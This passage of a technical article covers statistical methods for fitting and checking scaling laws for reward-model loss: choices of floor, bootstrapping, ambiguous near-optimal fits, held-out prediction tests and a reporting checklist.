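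This grid needs changing for reward models. Its starting floors are 0.37, 0.61, 1.0, 1.6 and 2.7, and the last three are above 0.693, the loss of a model that gives both responses equal probability. Starting floors for a reward model should run from zero to just below the lowest measured loss. The optimiser may not correct a bad start, since Li and colleagues found that most methods move the constants only slightly from their initial values.

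Fitting is simpler with one scaled quantity. Once the exponent is fixed, $E+Ax^{-\alpha}$ is a straight line in $x^{-\alpha}$, so ordinary regression gives the best $E$ and $A$ exactly, and only the exponent needs a search. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, describe a version of this method by Czech and colleagues for curves in several quantities. They note that it requires squared error on the raw loss, and that in their experience, which they call anecdotal, log residuals extrapolate better. Reward-model losses span a narrow range, so using raw residuals instead sacrifices little.

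Pretraining researchers learned about these problems from the Chinchilla fit. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from a figure in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper and refitted the curve. As Mlodozeniec and Frei recount, the published constants fitted the reconstructed points poorly. The published confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow, because the optimiser had stopped too early when refitting the resampled data.

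Li and colleagues refitted the same 245 reconstructed points in several ways. Starting from Hoffmann's published constants returned almost the same constants, although the full grid of starting values found a better fit. A fit that starts from published constants may therefore appear to confirm them. For Li and colleagues' own models, the full grid gave the law furthest from Hoffmann's. Changing the objective (squared, absolute, Huber or log-Huber) affected the results less than most other choices, but the recommended amounts of training data still varied widely. Most optimisers agreed with one another, and the exceptions followed no obvious pattern.

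They also recommend fixing the learning rate, or setting it by a formula, because separate sweeps for each size made their fits less stable. This conflicts with tuning every size equally. They attribute the instability to coarse sweeps, which leave each model a different distance from its best rate and so add noise, but they didn't have the compute to test this. A formula that follows the best rate would satisfy both concerns.

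Few papers give enough detail for a reader to repeat such checks. Of the 51 papers in one survey, 28 describe the curve fitting. Only 19 provide analysis code, though the survey gives this as 19 of 42 in its text and 19 of 51 in its summary table. The survey includes Gao and colleagues' study of reward models and lists its fitting method, objective and starting values as unspecified.

### Free, zero or measured floor

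A fit can leave the loss floor free, set it to zero, or hold it at a value measured separately. An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Five reward models train on 10,000, 40,000, 160,000, 640,000 and 2.56 million comparisons, and reach losses of 0.581, 0.555, 0.542, 0.527 and 0.521. The true curve has a floor of 0.50 and an exponent of 0.25, and the measured losses include errors of up to 0.002. The table gives the least-squares fit at each floor, where the typical miss is the root mean square of the residuals.

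| Floor | Exponent | Typical miss | Predicted loss at 41 million comparisons | Comparisons needed for a loss of 0.512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.0045 | 0.488 | 3.7 million |
| 0.45 | 0.116 | 0.0029 | 0.499 | 5.1 million |
| 0.48 | 0.172 | 0.0022 | 0.504 | 7.3 million |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.0014 | 0.510 | 20 million |
| 0.504 (free) | 0.274 | 0.0013 | 0.512 | 36 million |
| 0.51 | 0.322 | 0.0016 | 0.515 | 660 million |
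| 0.515 | 0.373 | 0.0021 | 0.518 | Never |

To decide which floors the data allow, let $S(E)$ be the sum of squared residuals at floor $E$, and $\sigma$ the noise in each loss. The floors in a 95% interval are roughly those with

$$\frac{S(E)-S_{\min}}{\sigma^2}\le 3.84.$$

If repeat runs show that $\sigma$ is 0.002, the interval for the floor runs from about 0.48 to just above 0.515. Across that interval, predicted losses at 41 million comparisons differ by only 0.014. But the data needed to reach a loss of 0.512 could be 7.3 million comparisons or infinite, because the curve is so flat there that a small change in loss corresponds to a huge change in data. Developers often need this second kind of prediction, the data required to reach a target loss, to set a budget. With noise of 0.0045, as in Lin and colleagues' single runs, even a floor of 0.40 would be acceptable.

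A floor of zero, already ruled out for human labels, also gives the worst fit here. Fitting the floor as a free parameter is reasonable on a wide ladder like this one, but the fitted value can be unstable or impossible. Amram, Faroughy and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation*, trained models to generate particle jets, the sprays of particles that collider experiments record. When they varied the amount of data, the free fit put the floor above the loss they had already reached with the largest dataset, so they clamped the floor to the lowest measured loss. This keeps the floor from exceeding any measured loss, but it also assumes that more data would not lower the loss.

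For a second metric, they measured the floor directly. The metric is a distance between the distributions of generated and real jets, and it stays above zero even for a perfect generator because two finite samples of real jets also differ. They measured a distance of 0.0087 ± 0.0019 between two sets of 50,000 real jets and fixed the floor at 0.0087 in the power law. The errors they quote for the other constants come from the least-squares fit with the floor fixed, so those errors appear to leave out the floor's uncertainty of about 22%.

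The equivalent for a reward model is a floor estimated from several labels per comparison, with the bias correction described earlier. The floor and the losses should be estimated on the same test comparisons, because this cancels some of the sampling error. With 2,000 comparisons, the sampling error in the loss is about 0.009, which could be nearly half of the largest model's excess over the floor in the example. A developer with a measured floor should still run the grid over a range around it.

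### Resampling the comparisons and the runs

The interval above allows for noise in the losses, provided someone has measured that noise. Bootstrapping, which means refitting to many randomly redrawn versions of the data, carries the same uncertainty through to the prediction. For a reward model it should redraw both test prompts and training runs, as Lin and colleagues did for their intervals:

1. Draw test prompts with replacement, using the same draw for every model, and recompute each loss.
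2. At each scale, draw training runs with replacement from the repeats and average their losses.
3. Refit the curve with the same starting values and stopping rule as the original fit.
4. Record the prediction at the target scale, repeat at least 1,000 times, and report the middle 95% of the predictions.

If the stopping rule ends the refits too early, they stay near their starting point and the interval comes out too narrow. This is the error that Besiroglu and colleagues found.

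Resampling the scales themselves is a mistake. Drawing five scales with replacement from a set of five gives three or fewer distinct scales 58% of the time, which is too few to check a power law plus constant.

Few developers can run many repeats, and with only two runs at each scale, the bootstrap understates the standard error by about 29%. Pooling the run-to-run variance across scales and adding simulated noise of that size to each loss is better. Amram and colleagues added simulated noise 2,000 times for their model-size curve, but they estimated it from the last 20 evaluations within each run, so their interval leaves out the variation between runs. Even without that variation, and with nine sizes spanning a factor of 3,400, the interval for the exponent was 0.28 to 0.63. Their data curve depended mostly on its smallest dataset, and removing that point shrank the range of fitted losses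 ninefold. Refitting after dropping each point in turn would reveal this kind of dependence in any curve.

### Near-optimal fits that disagree

Mlodozeniec and Frei asked how far apart the predictions of near-optimal curves can be. They called this problem the "Rashomon effect", the statistician Leo Breiman's term for cases where many different models describe the same data about equally well.

They fitted a power law plus constant to ten synthetic losses with 2% noise, at training budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{21}$ operations. Two of the fits had fitting losses within 0.12% of each other, and the better one was within 0.02% of the best possible. But at 300 times the largest budget, the two curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Across all curves within 1% of the best fit, predicted losses at that scale ranged from 0.120 to 0.239.

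The true loss is outside that range. The published formula puts it at about 0.045 at the target scale. The synthetic data follow two power laws joined at about $1.7\times10^{18}$ operations, with no floor, but every near-optimal curve fits the change of slope as an approach to a floor. The range therefore covers the uncertainty in the constants only if the shape is right, and more careful fitting can't reveal that the shape is wrong. This example was designed to be ambiguous, so the real ladders are better evidence of how common the problem is.

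They used four of these, all from language-model pretraining, with 81 to 149 runs each. On each one, they fitted the five-constant curve with the standard procedure, using 3,125 starting points, then searched for other curves that fitted the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest measured compute, the extreme curves' estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed 14- to 146-fold. The search can miss more extreme curves, so the true gap could be larger.

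Some of the range's width comes from poor optimisation. The standard fits had fitting losses between 2% and 180% above the minimum, so the range included curves that a better optimiser would have rejected. Using more starting points generally narrowed the range, but not always. On the ladder for Meta's Llama 3, 32 starting points gave a better fit than 3,125. There was not enough compute to prove how wide the range would be with perfect optimisation.

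To find out how close a fit is to the best possible, they used a method called branch and bound. It first rewrites the curve as

$$L=E+C\,r^{\,s},\qquad C=A\,x_{\min}^{-\alpha},\quad r=e^{-\alpha},\quad s=\ln\frac{x}{x_{\min}},$$

where $x_{\min}$ is the smallest measured scale. Since $s$ is never negative on the ladder, raising $E$, $C$ or $r$ can only raise the predicted loss. If each constant can lie anywhere in some interval (together, the intervals form a box), the lowest values give the lowest prediction at every measured scale and the highest values give the highest.

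For a box with $E$ between 0.40 and 0.45, $C$ between 0.10 and 0.12, and an exponent between 0.25 and 0.50, the predicted loss at the smallest dataset in the invented ladder above is between 0.50 and 0.57, but the measured loss is 0.581. At the largest dataset, the predicted loss is at most 0.48 and the measured loss is 0.521. Every curve in the box therefore misses these points by at least 0.011 and 0.041, while the best fit has a typical miss of 0.0013, so the method can discard the box without trying any curve in it. It cuts the remaining boxes in half and repeats until no surviving box could contain a fit much better than the best one found. To find the highest prediction at a target scale, the method searches the boxes in order of their highest possible predictions and stops when it reaches a box in which every curve fits within the tolerance.

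In the synthetic example, the search over three constants took under a minute for each end of the range. A reward-model ladder with one scaled quantity needs only three constants, so the method would be practical there. A fine grid over the floor and the exponent would work nearly as well, but without the proof.

The paper tested no reward-model ladders, so its numbers shouldn't be carried over to them. They have much less data, so their fits could well be more ambiguous. For squared residuals, a 95% interval includes curves whose sums of squares are up to roughly $1+3.84/(n-k)$ times the minimum, where $n$ is the number of points and $k$ the number of constants. With 149 runs and five constants, the limit is 2.7% above the minimum, close to the paper's 1% tolerance. With five models and three constants, it is nearly three times the minimum, so a 1% tolerance would badly understate the uncertainty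 on a typical reward-model ladder. The paper also acknowledges that its analysis treats each loss as exact and ignores variation between runs.

### Predicting the largest models

The most useful check is to leave the largest models out of the fit and predict them. Caballero and colleagues compare rival curves this way, using the root mean squared log error on the held-out points:

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\ln L_i-\ln\hat L_i\right)^2}.$$

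An error of 0.01 is a typical miss of about 1%. To choose settings for some of their curves, such as the number of breaks, they split the remaining points a second time, so that no fitting point exceeds a validation point in every scaled quantity at once. Without this rule, a curve could seem to extrapolate well when it was only interpolating between points it had seen. They then refit with the validation points included and keep the original held-out points separate.

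They also compared their full formula with three simplified versions. Given enough constants, all four can approximate any smooth surface, but the full formula extrapolated best on 8 of 9 language tasks and 14 of 23 image tasks. They attribute this to the limits built into it, such as a best and a worst possible loss. A reward-model curve can include both, with the worst possible loss set to $\ln 2$.

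In the invented ladder, the held-out model with 2.56 million comparisons has a measured loss of 0.521. Fitted to the other four losses, a log-linear curve predicts 0.508, a pure power law 0.509, and a power law with a free floor 0.519. Assuming no improvement over the largest fitted model gives 0.527, which is closer to the measured loss than the log-linear and pure power-law predictions, although both curves look reasonable on the points they were fitted to. The free-floor fit is accurate but sensitive to small changes in the data. Raising the fourth loss by 0.002 moves its fitted floor from 0.499 to 0.510 and its prediction from 0.519 to 0.523.

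Published accuracies allow the same test on real models, but only retrospectively. The table uses Chen and colleagues' judges and the score-based models from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*. Each fit uses the logarithm of model size and leaves out the largest model.

| Models | Sizes in the fit | Held-out size | Log-linear prediction | No improvement | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
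| Chen and colleagues' judges | 7B, 14B | 32B | 82.5% | 77.8% | 81.2% |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | 7B, 14B, 32B | 72B | 76.4% | 74.2% | 73.1% |

The log-linear curve predicts better than assuming no improvement in the first test and worse in the second, and it overestimates accuracy in both. A curve with an accuracy ceiling that passes exactly through the second study's three fitted points predicts 75.1% for the 72B model, which is closer than the log-linear curve's 76.4% but still worse than assuming no improvement. The accuracies alone don't show why the 72B model fell short. The first test also supports the logarithmic axis, since a line in the number of parameters would predict 87.8% for the 32B judge.

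The held-out models should be about as far beyond the fitted range as the models the developer wants to predict. An accurate prediction for a model four times larger is weak evidence that the fit will hold for one a hundred times larger. Mlodozeniec and Frei describe a much longer extrapolation in pretraining, where the team behind the open Delphi suite fitted 81 runs and held out seven larger ones, with up to about 275 times the compute. Delphi was also one of the four ladders on which equally good fits disagreed at least 14-fold, so the outcome of such a test can depend on which fit the optimiser happened to return. The fair test is to record the whole range of predictions in advance, then check whether the measured loss falls inside it and whether the range was narrow enough to be useful.

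If a ladder has too few models to leave the largest out of the final fit, the developer can hold them out for the test and then refit the curve to every point. The final curve's uncertainty range should be at least as wide as the error in the test. The developer can also remove more of the ladder and check whether the conclusion changes. When Li and colleagues kept only models of up to about 100 million parameters, the recommended ratio of data to model size shifted a great deal.

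Of the reward-model studies discussed here, Gao and colleagues' advance check of their best-of-N curve comes closest to such a test, but it covered extrapolation in the amount of optimisation, not in reward-model size.

### What to report

Li and colleagues propose a four-part checklist covering the hypothesis, training set-up, data collection and fitting. The table adapts it to reward models and adds the held-out test.

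| Part | What to report for a reward model |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The curve, its constants to at least three significant digits, and the unit of each scaled quantity (single parameters, millions or billions) |
| Training | The full recipe at each scale, the number of runs, and any overlap runs |
| Test data | The source and number of comparisons and prompts, the number of labels per comparison, and the agreement rate between annotators |
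| Measurement | Raw and rescaled loss of every run, accuracy, and the calibration comparisons used for rescaling |
| Fitting | The objective, weights, optimiser, starting values and stopping rule, and any points left out |
| Floor | Whether it was free, zero or measured, with the fit quality and prediction at each value on a grid |
| Prediction | The range of predictions at the target scale, from resampling both prompts and runs |
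| Held-out test | The scales left out, the prediction of each rival curve, the no-improvement baseline, and whether the predictions came before training |
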